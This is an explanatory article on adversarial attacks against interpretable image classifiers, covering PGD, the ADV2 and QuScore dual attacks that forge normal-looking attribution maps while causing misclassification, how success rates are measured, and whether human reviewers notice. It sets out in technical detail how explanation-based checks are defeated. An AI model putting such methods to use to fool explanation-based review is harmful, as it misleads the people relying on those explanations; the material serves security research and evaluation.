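# Attacks on Interpretable Deep Learning Systems: Success Rates, Attacker Requirements and Defences

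## What an interpretable deep learning system is and why it was expected to resist attack

An interpretable deep learning system pairs a classifier, which assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, with an interpreter, which explains each assignment. The classifier is a deep neural network. Training sets its many internal parameters, and even its builders cannot read the reasons for a decision from them. The interpreter is meant to give those reasons to a person, such as a doctor looking at a suspected tumour or an analyst deciding whether a file is malware. Noppel (2026) points out in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments* that the EU's data protection regulation and its AI Act also call for explanations of automated decisions.

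Most research on attacking these systems uses image classifiers. For example, the input $x$ might be a photograph of a dog on a lawn, 224 pixels on each side. The classifier $f$ assigns it one class from a list, $f(x) = c$, here "dog". The interpreter $g$ then produces an attribution map, $m = g(x; f)$, in which the number $m[i]$ scores how much pixel $i$ mattered to the decision. Software usually draws the map as a heatmap over the photograph, and for a sensible classifier the bright region covers the dog, perhaps mostly its face. The notation comes from *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018), an early and systematic security study of such systems. It includes $f$ in $g(x; f)$ because the map is supposed to describe how this particular network used the picture, which may have little to do with where the dog is. Noppel describes a classifier that recognised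 horses by a horse photographer's watermark, and a good map of that classifier's decisions would highlight the watermark.

### How interpreters produce their maps

Interpreters produce their maps in different ways, and each way gives an attacker something different to exploit. Zhang, Wang and colleagues group interpreters into four families and test one from each. All four work on a trained classifier without changing it.

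Gradient saliency, or GRAD, measures how much the network's probability for "dog" would move if a pixel changed very slightly. The gradient gives this for every pixel at once, and the map is its absolute value, $m = |\partial f_c(x)/\partial x|$, where $f_c(x)$ is the probability that the network gives to class $c$. The maps take little compute but are noisy, with bright specks on the lawn as well as on the dog. In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) raise the more basic objection that a purely linear classifier has the same gradient for every image, so the gradient can hardly show what mattered in a particular one.

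Class activation mapping, or CAM, uses the network's internal feature maps instead. The convolutional layers of an image classifier turn the photograph into a stack of small grids, each of which responds to some visual pattern and preserves roughly where the pattern occurred. CAM takes the last such stack and adds the grids together, weighting each by how much it counts towards the class:

$$m_c[i,j] = \sum_k w_{k,c}\, a_k[i,j]$$

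Here $a_k[i,j]$ is the response of grid $k$ at position $(i,j)$, and $w_{k,c}$ is that grid's weight for class $c$. In a network that shrinks the picture by a factor of 32, the dog photograph yields a 7-by-7 grid. CAM stretches this grid back to full size, so its map shows smooth blobs rather than the specks GRAD produces. The map also depends on the class. Noppel shows a photograph of a dog and a cat for which GradCAM, a close relative of CAM, highlights the dog for the class "labrador" and the cat for "tabby cat".

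MASK, the method that Fong and Vedaldi propose, works by experiment. It blurs parts of the photograph and searches for the smallest blurred area that makes the "dog" score collapse. Each pixel gets a mask value $m$ between 1 (leave alone) and 0 (delete), and the search minimises

$$\lambda \lVert 1-m \rVert_1 + f_c(\Phi(x;m))$$

where $\Phi(x;m)$ is the photograph after blurring. The left-hand term charges for the area deleted, and the right-hand term is whatever probability of "dog" survives. MASK has to solve this afresh for each picture, in about 300 rounds of gradient descent. The plain version fails in an instructive way: the search tends to find structured patterns that confuse the network without hiding the object, such as swirls along the rim of a cup. Fong and Vedaldi suppress these by making the mask coarse and smooth and by jittering it at random. They describe the search as complementary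 to the one that produces adversarial inputs, so the interpreter and the attack are close relatives from the start.

Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, kept the masking idea but replaced the search with a second network, trained on 250,000 images for each classifier to output a mask directly. Training favours a small, smooth mask that lets the classifier recognise the object from the part it keeps but not from the part it removes. Once trained, this interpreter, known as RTS, handles more than a hundred pictures a second without access to the classifier, so each map it produces is a learned prediction about the classifier.

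### Adversarial inputs and projected gradient descent

Small, deliberate changes to a picture, too faint for a person to notice, can make a neural network misclassify it. An adversarial input $x_*$ is a benign input $x_\circ$ altered in this way, so that $f(x_*) = c_t \neq f(x_\circ)$, where $c_t$ is the class the attacker wants. Say the attacker wants the dog to come out as "goldfish". (Some attackers settle for any wrong class, which is easier.)

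The perturbation budget, $\varepsilon$, keeps the change hard to see. A common rule is that no colour value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. Zhang, Wang and colleagues set $\varepsilon = 0.031$ on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Other attacks move pixels instead of recolouring them, and their budget limits the total distortion.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way of spending the budget, and later work credits it to *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). It repeats one update:

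$$x_{\text{new}} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big[\,x_{\text{old}} - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla L(f(x_{\text{old}}), c_t)\big)\big]$$

The loss $L$ measures how far the network's answer is from "goldfish". Its gradient $\nabla L$ shows how changing each colour value would affect the loss, and $\mathrm{sign}$ keeps only the direction that would increase it, up or down, not the size. The attack moves every value a small step $\alpha$ in the opposite direction, 1/255 in these experiments. The projection $\Pi$ then brings any value that differs from the original photograph by more than $\varepsilon$ back to that limit. The attack starts from the unaltered photograph and repeats these steps. In tests by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, it ran for at most 1,000 rounds and produced the chosen wrong class every time against ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier.

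The interpreter $g$ appears nowhere in the formula.

### Why explanations looked like a defence

That absence led to the hope that explanations would expose attacks. PGD changes the photograph in whatever way lowers the loss for "goldfish", without taking the map into account. The photograph still shows a dog on a lawn, so an accurate map has no goldfish to highlight. It should instead highlight something irrelevant, such as a patch of grass or a corner of sky. A person who checks the map would notice that it doesn't support the answer, and a program trained on maps might detect this without a person's help.

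Early results were encouraging. Fong and Vedaldi found that adversarial images gave "visually distinct, abnormal masks". They trained a small network to tell clean images from adversarial ones by their maps alone. It was right 93.6% of the time with MASK's maps, far better than with those of the other interpreters they tried. Blurring the region that the mask picked out restored the classifier's original answer in about 41% of cases. In *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations with Saliency*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018) built a detector that takes in both the picture and the map, on the premise that a model that misclassifies "always learns wrong features and shows wrong saliency as well". *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2019) gives the example of a photograph of people in a boat, where the people are among the top 2% of pixels by attribution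 before the attack but not after it.

Other detectors reduce the map to a few numbers. *ML-LOO* (2019) separates adversarial from natural images with simple statistics of how much the attribution scores differ from one another. *SoK: Modeling Explainability in Security Analytics* (2022) uses a single threshold, flagging an image when the median absolute deviation of the scores, a measure of their spread, exceeds 0.011. Both used small images from standard test collections. *Detection Defense Against Adversarial Attacks with Saliency Map* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2020) extended the approach to the larger photographs of ImageNet, combining saliency maps with added noise and looking for inconsistencies.

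When Zhang, Wang and colleagues ran ordinary PGD against ResNet-50, the maps drifted for all four families. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average map value moved by 0.10 for GRAD, 0.22 for both CAM and RTS, and 0.28 for MASK. In their sample pictures, a person can easily pick out the altered images by looking at the maps.

But the argument has weaknesses even before anyone tries to defeat it. Those distances compare the map of the altered photograph with the map of the original, but a reviewer has no original and must judge from one picture and one map whether the map is odd. Unaltered pictures can produce odd maps too. Fong and Vedaldi's map for a picture of chocolate sauce highlighted the spoon rather than the jar, apparently because the training pictures of chocolate sauce contain more spoons than jars. The horse classifier that relied on a watermark would also produce odd maps without any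 attack. An odd map is therefore evidence that something is wrong, but the problem may be the classifier, and a reviewer who treats every odd map as an attack will raise false alarms.

The larger problem is that Fong and Vedaldi's adversarial images came from a method designed only to cause misclassification, so 93.6% is the accuracy against an attacker who ignores the check on the map. The obvious next step for an attacker who knows about the check is to include the map in the loss alongside the class. Zhang, Wang and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the belief in explanations as a safeguard "has yet to be rigorously tested", and they built such an attack, ADV2, to test it.

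Noppel argues that if an attacker can forge a system's explanations, the system may be more vulnerable than one that gives none, because operators tend to accept a plausible explanation map without further scrutiny.

### What the attacker wants

Some attackers want to change only the decision, for example from dog to goldfish, and don't try to control the map. Ordinary PGD does this, and the security argument above addresses only this kind of attack.

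An explanation-only attack changes a model's explanation but not its decision. For example, a classifier still predicts "dog", but the heatmap highlights the lawn. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) attributes the first such attack to Ghorbani and colleagues. That attack works much like PGD, except that each step follows the gradient of the change in the explanation while keeping the predicted class the same. An attacker may want to distract an analyst or waste the time of a developer debugging a model that has nothing wrong with it. *eXIAA* (2025) argues that researchers have paid these attacks too little attention because most look impractical, requiring access to the model, the ability to modify its weights, or many steps. It proposes a version without these requirements.

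A dual attack changes the decision and also controls the map. The classifier labels a photograph of a dog "goldfish" while the heatmap still highlights the dog, or any other region the attacker chooses. This aim directly threatens the security argument, because a reviewer who checks the map finds nothing wrong. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) reports the same failure in classifiers of time series, including heart recordings. The predictions change, but the explanations still look like the originals.

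The term "dual attack" has no settled definition. Noppel and Wressnegger (2024), in *SoK: Explainable Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments*, use "dual" only for attacks that change both the decision and the map, and have a separate name for those that leave the map unchanged. The broader sense of the term covers both kinds.

| What the attacker changes | Decision on the dog photograph | Attribution map | Term in Noppel and Wressnegger |
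|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only | "goldfish" | wherever it falls | prediction-only |
| Explanation only | "dog" | moved, for instance to the lawn | prediction-preserving |
| Decision, with the normal map kept | "goldfish" | still on the dog | explanation-preserving |
| Decision and map | "goldfish" | moved to a region of the attacker's choice | dual |

### What the attacker knows

With white-box access, the attacker knows the classifier and the interpreter completely, including their architectures and parameters. With gray-box access, the attacker knows only part of this, for instance the classifier but not which interpreter accompanies it. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs. (Papers also apply these words to interpreters, where "black-box" means that the interpreter itself needs nothing but the classifier's outputs. The usage is loose: Fong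 and Vedaldi call the classifier a black box, and MASK still computes its gradients.)

PGD as written above needs white-box access because it uses the gradient of the loss. Zhang, Wang and colleagues assume this access throughout and defend the assumption as realistic. They argue that an attacker with only black-box access can train a surrogate classifier on the target's outputs, and that this often provides a surrogate interpreter too, since interpreters are often derived directly from the classifier. In 2018 they left experiments to test this for later work.

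An interpretable system may also reveal more than its owner intends. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (2026) reviews 25 studies in which attackers used explanations to copy models or uncover their training data. It treats knowledge of the model separately from disclosure through explanations. A service that keeps every parameter secret but returns gradients as explanations can let an attacker learn nearly as much as white-box access would.

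## How attack success is measured

An attack success rate is the number of successful attempts divided by the number of attempts, so an attack that fools the classifier on 980 of 1,000 photographs scores 98%. The difficulty is deciding what counts as an attempt and as a success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that comparing two such rates makes sense only if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them validly. They discuss attacks on language models, but their medical analogy also applies to image classifiers. Comparing a new drug's two-year survival rate with an old drug's three-year rate would not show which drug is better, however many patients took part.

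The dual attacks ADV2 and QuScore have similar success rates on ImageNet photographs, but the rates are measured under different rules. ADV2, a white-box attack from Zhang and colleagues, scores 96% to 100%. QuScore, a black-box attack from Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues (2023) in *Microbial Genetic Algorithm-based Black-box Attack against Interpretable Deep Learning Systems*, scores 95% to 100%.

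| Setting | ADV2 | QuScore |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | one wrong class, drawn at random beforehand | any wrong class |
| Eligible images | correctly classified | correctly classified with over 60% confidence |
| Perturbation budget per colour value | 0.031, about 8/255 | 8/255 |
| Limit on effort | 1,000 iterations | 50,000 queries |
| Condition for success | misclassification | misclassification |

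### What moves the rate

Untargeted attacks, which accept any wrong class, tend to have higher success rates than targeted ones for the same effort. For the dog on the lawn, the nearest wrong class may be a similar breed. Untargeted rates also include some labels that people wouldn't call errors. Stock and Cisse (2017), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, ran an untargeted attack on the classifier ResNet-101 and asked five crowd workers per altered photograph whether the network's new label was relevant. The workers judged 22.01% of the labels relevant. In one case, the attack changed the label from "jeep" to "ambulance" for a photograph of a jeep with a red cross on it.

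An attack's success rate depends on which images are counted. Stock and Cisse's attack cut the network's accuracy from 77.31% to 7.96%. Counting every wrong answer after the attack gives a success rate of 92%, but the network had already misclassified 23% of the images. The attack flipped about 90% of those it had classified correctly. ADV2 and QuScore avoid this inflation by starting from correctly classified images. QuScore's extra 60% confidence rule probably makes its task harder, since images classified with lower confidence are likely to be closer to changing class.

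A larger perturbation budget raises success, sometimes steeply. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked six commercial models that describe pictures in words, with no interpreter involved. The attack's average success rose from 47.7% at a budget of 8/255 to 67.3% at 12/255 and 81.4% at 16/255. The best rival attack was weaker at every equal budget, but its 69.7% at 16/255 is higher than the 67.3% at 12/255, so comparing results from different budgets can rank the attacks wrongly.

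Attack success also depends on the file format. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, found that most images from weaker attacks were classified correctly again once saved as JPEG files. They needed a perturbation size of 16/255 to get images that still fooled the network. A success rate computed before saving may therefore overstate how often the attack would work with the files an attacker sends.

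The budget only limits how much each pixel can change, so several papers measure how visible the result is with the noise rate, which is 1 minus structural similarity. Structural similarity compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two pictures, and equals 1 when they are identical. With the same budget of 8/255, QuScore's average noise rate was about 0.20 on ImageNet photographs and 0.04 on the tiny pictures in the CIFAR collections, so noise rates from different collections are not comparable.

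More iterations give the attack more chances to improve its input, which may raise misclassification confidence (the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong class) before it raises the success rate. ADV2's average confidence was at least 0.98 in tests by Zhang and colleagues. In *Hardening Interpretable Deep Learning Systems* (2023), Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues reran ADV2 with 300 iterations and still got 100% success on ImageNet-style photographs, but with an average confidence of 0.671. They also used other photographs and two more classifiers, so the iteration count may not explain the whole drop. Confidence matters because an operator can reject uncertain labels. Nguyen and colleagues found that the best automatic rule for their classifier on ImageNet was to accept labels with a confidence of at least 0.55. Most papers would count an attack as successful if the classifier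 wrongly labelled an image "goldfish" with a confidence of 0.4, but this rule would reject the label.

The main resource a black-box attack uses is queries, and the mean and median number can differ widely. QuScore's mean on ImageNet ranges from 158 to 480 queries, depending on the models and the interpreter, but its median is 5. The attack prepares five candidate images in advance on a surrogate model, so at least half of the successful attacks needed no further search. A defender who blocks an account after 100 queries would miss all of those. Where the mean is 480, the half of successful attacks that used the most queries must average at least $2 \times 480 - 5 = 955$.

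The mean also covers successful attacks only. In that most expensive case, against the classifier Inception-V3, about 5% of attempts failed, and an attempt fails only after using up its 50,000 queries. The average over all attempts is then roughly

$$0.95 \times 480 + 0.05 \times 50{,}000 \approx 2{,}960$$

which is six times the published mean. An attacker who could give up early would pay much less and lose little success.

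### Comparing two attribution maps

The figures so far don't measure an attack's effect on the explanation. Researchers judge that by comparing the explanation maps of the altered and original images, but they have no standard method for the comparison.

The $L_1$ distance is the average absolute difference per pixel:

$$d(m_*, m_\circ) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|\,m_*[i] - m_\circ[i]\,\big|$$

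where $m_\circ$ is the original map, $m_*$ the map after the attack and $n$ the number of pixels. With scores between 0 and 1, identical maps have distance 0. The weakness is that most of a typical map is dark, and dark areas agree with each other. Suppose one map highlights 2% of the pixels, on the dog, and the other highlights a different 2%, on the lawn. They share nothing that a reviewer would look at, yet their distance is only 0.04. That is also the average distance that ADV2 achieved for the speckled maps of gradient saliency, against 0.10 for ordinary PGD. The comparison with PGD is informative, but 0.04 alone is not.

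Rank correlation ignores the size of the scores and compares their order. It ranks the pixels of each map from most to least important and computes

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of pixel $i$ and no two pixels tie. The result is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse order. Dimming the whole map by half leaves $\rho$ at 1, which is sensible, because software usually rescales the brightness of a heatmap anyway. But every pixel counts equally, so the order of thousands of almost-zero scores on the lawn can outweigh the order of the few bright ones on the dog.

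Intersection over union comes closest to what a person sees. It turns each map into a highlighted region and divides the overlap by the combined area:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Zhang and colleagues call a map plausible if its IoU with the original exceeds 0.5. They took this threshold from object detection, where it determines whether a predicted box counts as a correct detection. It is a lenient test for a forged explanation, because two regions of equal size pass if they share just over two thirds of their area. If the new region lies entirely inside the old one, it can leave out almost half of it, possibly including the dog's entire head.

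IoU also depends on the binarisation threshold, the score above which a pixel counts as highlighted. For example, suppose a picture has 100 pixels, with 10 on a dog's face, 30 on its body and 60 on the lawn. The original map scores the face pixels 0.95, the body pixels 0.45 and the lawn pixels 0.05. The attack lowers the face pixels to 0.45 and raises ten lawn pixels to 0.95, which moves the brightest spot to the lawn.

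| Threshold | Region in the original map | Region after the attack | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | everything | everything | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | face and body | face, body and ten lawn pixels | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | face | ten lawn pixels | 0 |

The same pair of maps can therefore pass perfectly or fail completely, depending on the threshold. QuScore's evaluation averages the IoU over nine thresholds, which would give this pair about 0.36 if the thresholds ran from 0.1 to 0.9. Averaging keeps researchers from picking a threshold that favours their results, but a cutoff of 0.5 on the average IoU is a different test from the one that Zhang and colleagues apply. The problem doesn't arise for the interpreter RTS, because its maps are already binary. Highlighting a fixed share of pixels in every map, such as the top 10%, also avoids it.

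### The missing joint success rate

A dual attack works only if the wrong class and the convincing map occur on the same image. Zhang and colleagues build both conditions into their formal definition of ADV2, but the success rate they report checks the class alone, and they give map similarity separately, as averages. The QuScore paper does the same, and calls misclassification "the ultimate goal of the attack". So neither gives the joint success rate, which for $N$ attempts would be

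$$J = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{\text{attempts with the wrong class and } \mathrm{IoU} > 0.5\}$$

The averages do put limits on it. Against ResNet-50 with the interpreter MASK, ADV2 caused misclassification in 98% of trials, and the mean IoU was 0.65. Assume that this mean covers all trials, and let $p$ be the share of maps that score above 0.5. Those maps score at most 1 and the others at most 0.5, so

$$0.65 \le 1 \cdot p + 0.5\,(1-p), \qquad \text{hence } p \ge 0.30$$

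At least 30% of the maps pass, and 2% of trials failed to change the class. The joint success rate could therefore be anywhere from 28% to 98%. It is 28% if only 30% of the maps pass and all the failed trials are among them, and 98% if every map passes.

Almost all of that range comes from not knowing how the IoU scores are spread around their mean. If the paper reported the share of maps with an IoU above 0.5, the range would shrink to at most two percentage points. The range is also much narrower when the mean is high. For RTS, with 100% misclassification and a mean IoU of 0.93, the same reasoning gives a joint rate of at least 86%.

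The same calculation is needed for ordinary PGD, because some of its maps will pass by luck. Its mean IoU against MASK was 0.21, so at most 42% of its maps can have scored above 0.5, and its joint rate lies between 0 and 42%. This overlaps with ADV2's range of 28% to 98%. The averages alone therefore can't rule out that the two attacks do equally well, though the sample maps make that very unlikely.

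QuScore reports a median IoU above 0.8 and a misclassification rate of 95%. At least half of the maps therefore score above 0.8, so at least 45% of attacks both cause a misclassification and produce a map above that threshold. This bound relies on QuScore's own version of IoU.

### Sampling error

Even a well-defined rate is an estimate from a limited number of images. If an attack succeeds on 180 of 200, the standard error is

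$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{200}} \approx 0.021$$

and a 95% confidence interval extends about 4 percentage points either way, from roughly 86% to 94%. With 1,000 images it extends about 2 points. An attack with 94% success on another 200 images would not be demonstrably better. Running both attacks on the same images and counting where they disagree gives a sharper comparison.

Some published differences are far smaller than this. Under one attack framework, *Hardening Interpretable Deep Learning Systems* lists average ImageNet success rates of 98.4%, 98.4% and 98.3% for ADV2 and two newer attacks, which are too close to rank. The interval covers only random variation in which images are chosen, not a change of classifier or a success condition that measures the wrong thing. On 1,000 images, sampling error adds at most about 3 points of uncertainty to a joint rate, whereas not reporting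 the joint rate leaves 70 points of uncertainty.

### Whether people notice

The 0.5 rule is a proxy for whether a human reviewer would find nothing odd about the map. There is little evidence that maps meeting the rule would pass such a review. The evaluations of ADV2 and QuScore rely on the measures above and the researchers' own inspection of sample maps. Nguyen and colleagues wrote in 2021 that no earlier work on manipulating heatmaps had studied the effect on the people who use them. No study yet seems to have tested whether independent reviewers notice a dual attack, though existing user studies address related questions.

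The closest study is by Nguyen and colleagues, who showed 320 lay participants photographs with a classifier's label and confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Some participants also saw a heatmap, and others saw three training images of the predicted class. A third of the photographs in the pool were adversarial, made with ordinary PGD, and the researchers did not tell participants which. On everyday ImageNet objects, the heatmaps did no harm and may have helped a little. On dog breeds, both heatmaps and example images tended to make people accept the wrong label. The researchers' explanation for the heatmaps is that they mark a rough area of the dog without picking out any feature that separates one breed from another.

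The breed results are more relevant because reviewers depend on the map when a label is hard to judge unaided, as with a skin lesion, whereas anyone can see that a dog labelled "goldfish" is an error. In the experiment, explanations backfired on the breeds. Expertise in machine learning didn't solve the problem either. Five researchers using heatmaps rejected the wrong label in 32 of 46 adversarial trials (70%, with a sampling error of about 13 points). The attack used throughout the experiment was not designed to keep the map normal.

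In *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021) point out that the usual definition of an adversarial input assumes a person who sees only the input. When the person also sees the output, they argue, researchers should ask separately whether that person agrees with the predicted class and with the explanation. In one of their scenarios, a doctor has made a wrong diagnosis that the model would have corrected, and the attacker alters the scan so that the model confirms the mistake. This counts towards the success rate like any other misclassification, though the doctor is far less likely to question it.

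Another hint comes from Stock and Cisse's crowd workers, whose agreement with the network's adversarial labels rose from 22.01% to 30.80% when they saw only the parts of the photograph that an interpreter had marked as important, instead of the whole photograph. Stock and Cisse present this as good news because explanations make the errors look more reasonable to users, but that is also why it is bad for security. However, the workers never saw the photograph and the explanation together, which is how a reviewer would normally see them.

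There is also little reason to think that IoU predicts what people do. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether a higher IoU between heatmaps and boxes that people had drawn around the object went with more accurate decisions by users. The correlation was 0.22 at best and close to zero in the other cases. The study doesn't refute the 0.5 rule, because it used unaltered, correctly classified photographs and compared heatmaps with boxes rather than with other heatmaps, but the rule still needs its own test on people.

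Other studies suggest that reviewers would struggle to recognise an abnormal map. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) found that maps taught people about some features the network responds to, but gave them very limited help in predicting its output on new images. *Debiased-CAM to mitigate image perturbations with faithful visual explanations of machine learning* (2020) notes that users tend to over-trust wrong explanations, which makes their ratings an unreliable measure. Ratings are still common. For *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students scored maps on how sufficient they were and how much they inspired trust in the classification. Maps from a successful dual attack would presumably score well on both.

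### What a complete result should report

- The attacker's goal, the rule for choosing images, the perturbation budget, and the limit on iterations or queries, with success checked on images saved in an ordinary file format.
- The joint success rate, with the binarisation rule and the results at several IoU cut-offs, since 0.5 has no special standing for explanations.
- The same joint rate for an attack that ignores the map, and the IoU that harmless random noise of the same size produces. Without these, nobody can tell how much of the similarity is the attack's doing.
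- The number of images and a confidence interval, and preferably the class, confidence and IoU for each image, from which others could compute any joint rate they wanted.
- For black-box attacks, the mean and median number of queries, with failed attempts included in at least one version of the mean.
- A test on people who don't know which images are altered, using a task where they can't simply see the right answer. It should mix unaltered images, ordinary adversarial inputs and dual attacks, and report false alarms as well as detections, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every attack.

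## How one altered input can deceive both classifier and interpreter

ADV2, the white-box attack from the last section, is projected gradient descent (PGD) with a second term in its loss. Ordinary PGD only lowers the classifier's loss for the target class, "goldfish". ADV2 also lowers the distance between the interpreter's attribution map and the map the attacker wants.

Zhang and colleagues start from an ideal version of the problem: find the smallest change to the photograph for which the classifier outputs the class $c_t$ and the interpreter outputs exactly the map $m_t$. Both conditions depend on the pixels in a highly non-linear way, so this is hard to solve as it stands. They therefore fix the size of the change in advance and turn the two conditions into penalties:

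$$\min_x\ \Big[-\log f_{c_t}(x) \;+\; \lambda\,\lVert g(x;f) - m_t\rVert_2^2\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert x - x_\circ\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The first term is the prediction loss, in which $f_{c_t}(x)$ is the probability of the target class. The loss is 0 when the probability of "goldfish" is 1, and about 6.9 when it is 0.001. The second term contains the interpretation loss, which is the squared difference between the two maps, summed over all pixels. The condition on the right is the perturbation budget.

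Usually $m_t$ is the map of the unaltered photograph, though the attacker can use any map. Keeping the original map is harder than it sounds, because the interpreter explains whichever class the classifier has just chosen. After a successful attack, it explains why the classifier chose "goldfish", yet its map must still highlight the dog.

The weight $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between the two losses. For gradient saliency (GRAD) it was 0.007, which looks negligible until one counts the pixels. Ordinary PGD left GRAD's maps with a typical error of 0.14 per pixel. Squared and summed over the 50,176 pixels of a 224-by-224 map, that comes to about 983, and

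$$0.007 \times 983 \approx 6.9$$

Taken at face value, the formula penalises a map as wrong as PGD's about as much as a one-in-a-thousand probability for "goldfish".

The attack then runs the usual PGD update on the combined loss. Each step uses only the sign of the gradient, so the term with the steeper slope determines whether each colour value goes up or down. Zhang and colleagues found it inefficient to pursue both aims from the start. They first run about 400 steps of ordinary PGD, which quickly gets the picture misclassified, then add the map term and search for a misclassified picture with the intended map.

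### Getting a usable gradient from each interpreter

The attacker must be able to work out how a small change in each pixel would alter the map. This is easy for class activation mapping (CAM), because its map is a weighted sum of the network's last feature grids, which respond smoothly enough to the pixels. The attacker can therefore treat CAM as a second network that shares most of its layers with the classifier. The other three interpreters each need a workaround.

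The GRAD map is the derivative of the class probability with respect to the pixels. To change the map, the attack needs the derivative of that derivative, which is of little use in most image classifiers. These classifiers are built from ReLUs, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, so the slope of a ReLU is either 1 or 0. The class scores of such a network are therefore made up of linear pieces. Within each piece the slope is constant and its own derivative is zero, so the interpretation loss gives the search hardly any direction.

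Zhang and colleagues get round this by replacing the ReLU's slope with a smooth stand-in while they compute gradients:

$$h(z) = \begin{cases} z/\sqrt{z^2+\tau} & z \ge 0\\[2pt] 1 + z/\sqrt{z^2+\tau} & z < 0\end{cases}$$

With $\tau = 10^{-4}$, $h$ is 0.995 at $z = 0.1$ and 0.005 at $z = -0.1$, very close to ReLU's true slopes of 1 and 0, but $h$ is nowhere flat. The attack uses $h$ only to find search directions and leaves the classifier unchanged. This worked much better than using the unmodified ReLU or a sigmoid curve.

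Another difficulty with GRAD is that the search sometimes drives the classifier's probability for "goldfish" to 1. The prediction loss then has no gradient, and the search for a better map stalls. To avoid this, the attack draws its target probability at random from between 0.95 and 1, and narrows the range to between 0.99 and 1 as it proceeds.

(GradCAM, the relative of CAM, takes its weights from gradients and so inherits part of GRAD's problem. Its feature grids still respond to the pixels, and that turned out to be enough. The attack caused misclassification every time, with an average map distance of 0.07 against 0.22 for ordinary PGD.)

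RTS is a separate network that, once trained, produces its mask without using the classifier. An encoder, here a ResNet trained on ImageNet, turns the photograph into features, and a second part draws the mask from those features. Attacks that penalised only the finished mask often failed. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the encoder's large role in producing the mask, and they add a third loss term, the difference between the encoder's output for the altered photograph and its output for the target class. The altered photograph therefore has to match the target class, here goldfish, in both the encoder and the classifier.

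**MASK.** Here the obstacle is more basic, because MASK has no formula to differentiate. It finds its map by a search of its own, so the attack is an optimisation with another optimisation inside it:

$$\min_x\ \ell_{\text{adv}}(x, m_*(x)) \quad\text{where}\quad m_*(x) = \arg\min_m\ \ell_{\text{map}}(m; x)$$

Here $\ell_{\text{adv}}$ is the combined loss from above and $\ell_{\text{map}}$ is the quantity that MASK minimises. Rerunning MASK after every small change to the picture would be very slow. Holding the map fixed while the picture changes doesn't work either, because the interpretation loss then no longer depends on the picture.

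There is an exact answer in principle. At the map MASK settles on, the gradient of $\ell_{\text{map}}$ with respect to the map is zero, and it must remain zero as the picture changes. Differentiating that condition gives

$$\frac{\partial m_*}{\partial x} = -\big(\nabla^2_{mm}\,\ell_{\text{map}}\big)^{-1}\,\nabla^2_{mx}\,\ell_{\text{map}}$$

But this requires inverting a large matrix of second derivatives, and with ReLU networks those second derivatives can vanish. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that $\ell_{\text{map}}$ is not strictly smooth enough for the derivation, which they use only to show why an approximation should work.

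The approximation keeps a running estimate $m$ of the map and alternates between two moves. First it improves $m$ by a few steps of MASK's own search on the current picture. Then it changes the picture to lower

$$\ell_{\text{adv}}\big(x,\ m - \xi\,\nabla_m \ell_{\text{map}}(m; x)\big)$$

The second argument is the map after MASK's search takes one more step of size $\xi$. That step depends on the picture, so a gradient exists again. In effect, the attack accounts for MASK's next step when it changes the picture. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a game in which a leader anticipates a follower's reply.

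The attack needed several more adjustments to work reliably. Its running estimate drifts away from what MASK would produce, so every 50 rounds the attack discards the estimate and runs MASK properly. It also splits each change to the picture into two steps, the first towards the wrong class and the second towards the right map. To give the class priority, it looks for the largest second step that keeps the classifier's confidence in "goldfish" above a set threshold.

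### What ADV2 achieved in 2018

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 photographs for each of two convolutional classifiers, the 50-layer ResNet-50 and the 169-layer DenseNet-169, which correctly classify about 77% and 78% of ImageNet photographs. The main text gives a limit of 1,000 iterations, but this is approximate, since the parameter tables list 800 for GRAD and 1,200 for CAM and RTS.

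In the table, the first figure in each cell is for ResNet-50 and the second for DenseNet-169. Map distance is the $L_1$ distance from the original map.

| Interpreter | ADV2 misclassification | Map distance, ordinary PGD | Map distance, ADV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAD | 100% / 100% | 0.10 / 0.11 | 0.04 / 0.05 |
| CAM | 100% / 100% | 0.22 / 0.31 | 0.05 / 0.04 |
| MASK | 98% / 96% | 0.28 / 0.27 | 0.09 / 0.09 |
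| RTS | 100% / 100% | 0.22 / 0.26 | 0.01 / 0.02 |

Trying to deceive the interpreter as well as the classifier barely reduced the misclassification rate, and only MASK, which uses a nested search, caused any failures. The map distances fell by 55% to 95%. The mean intersection over union (IoU) with the original map was above 0.5 for every interpreter and above 0.9 for RTS.

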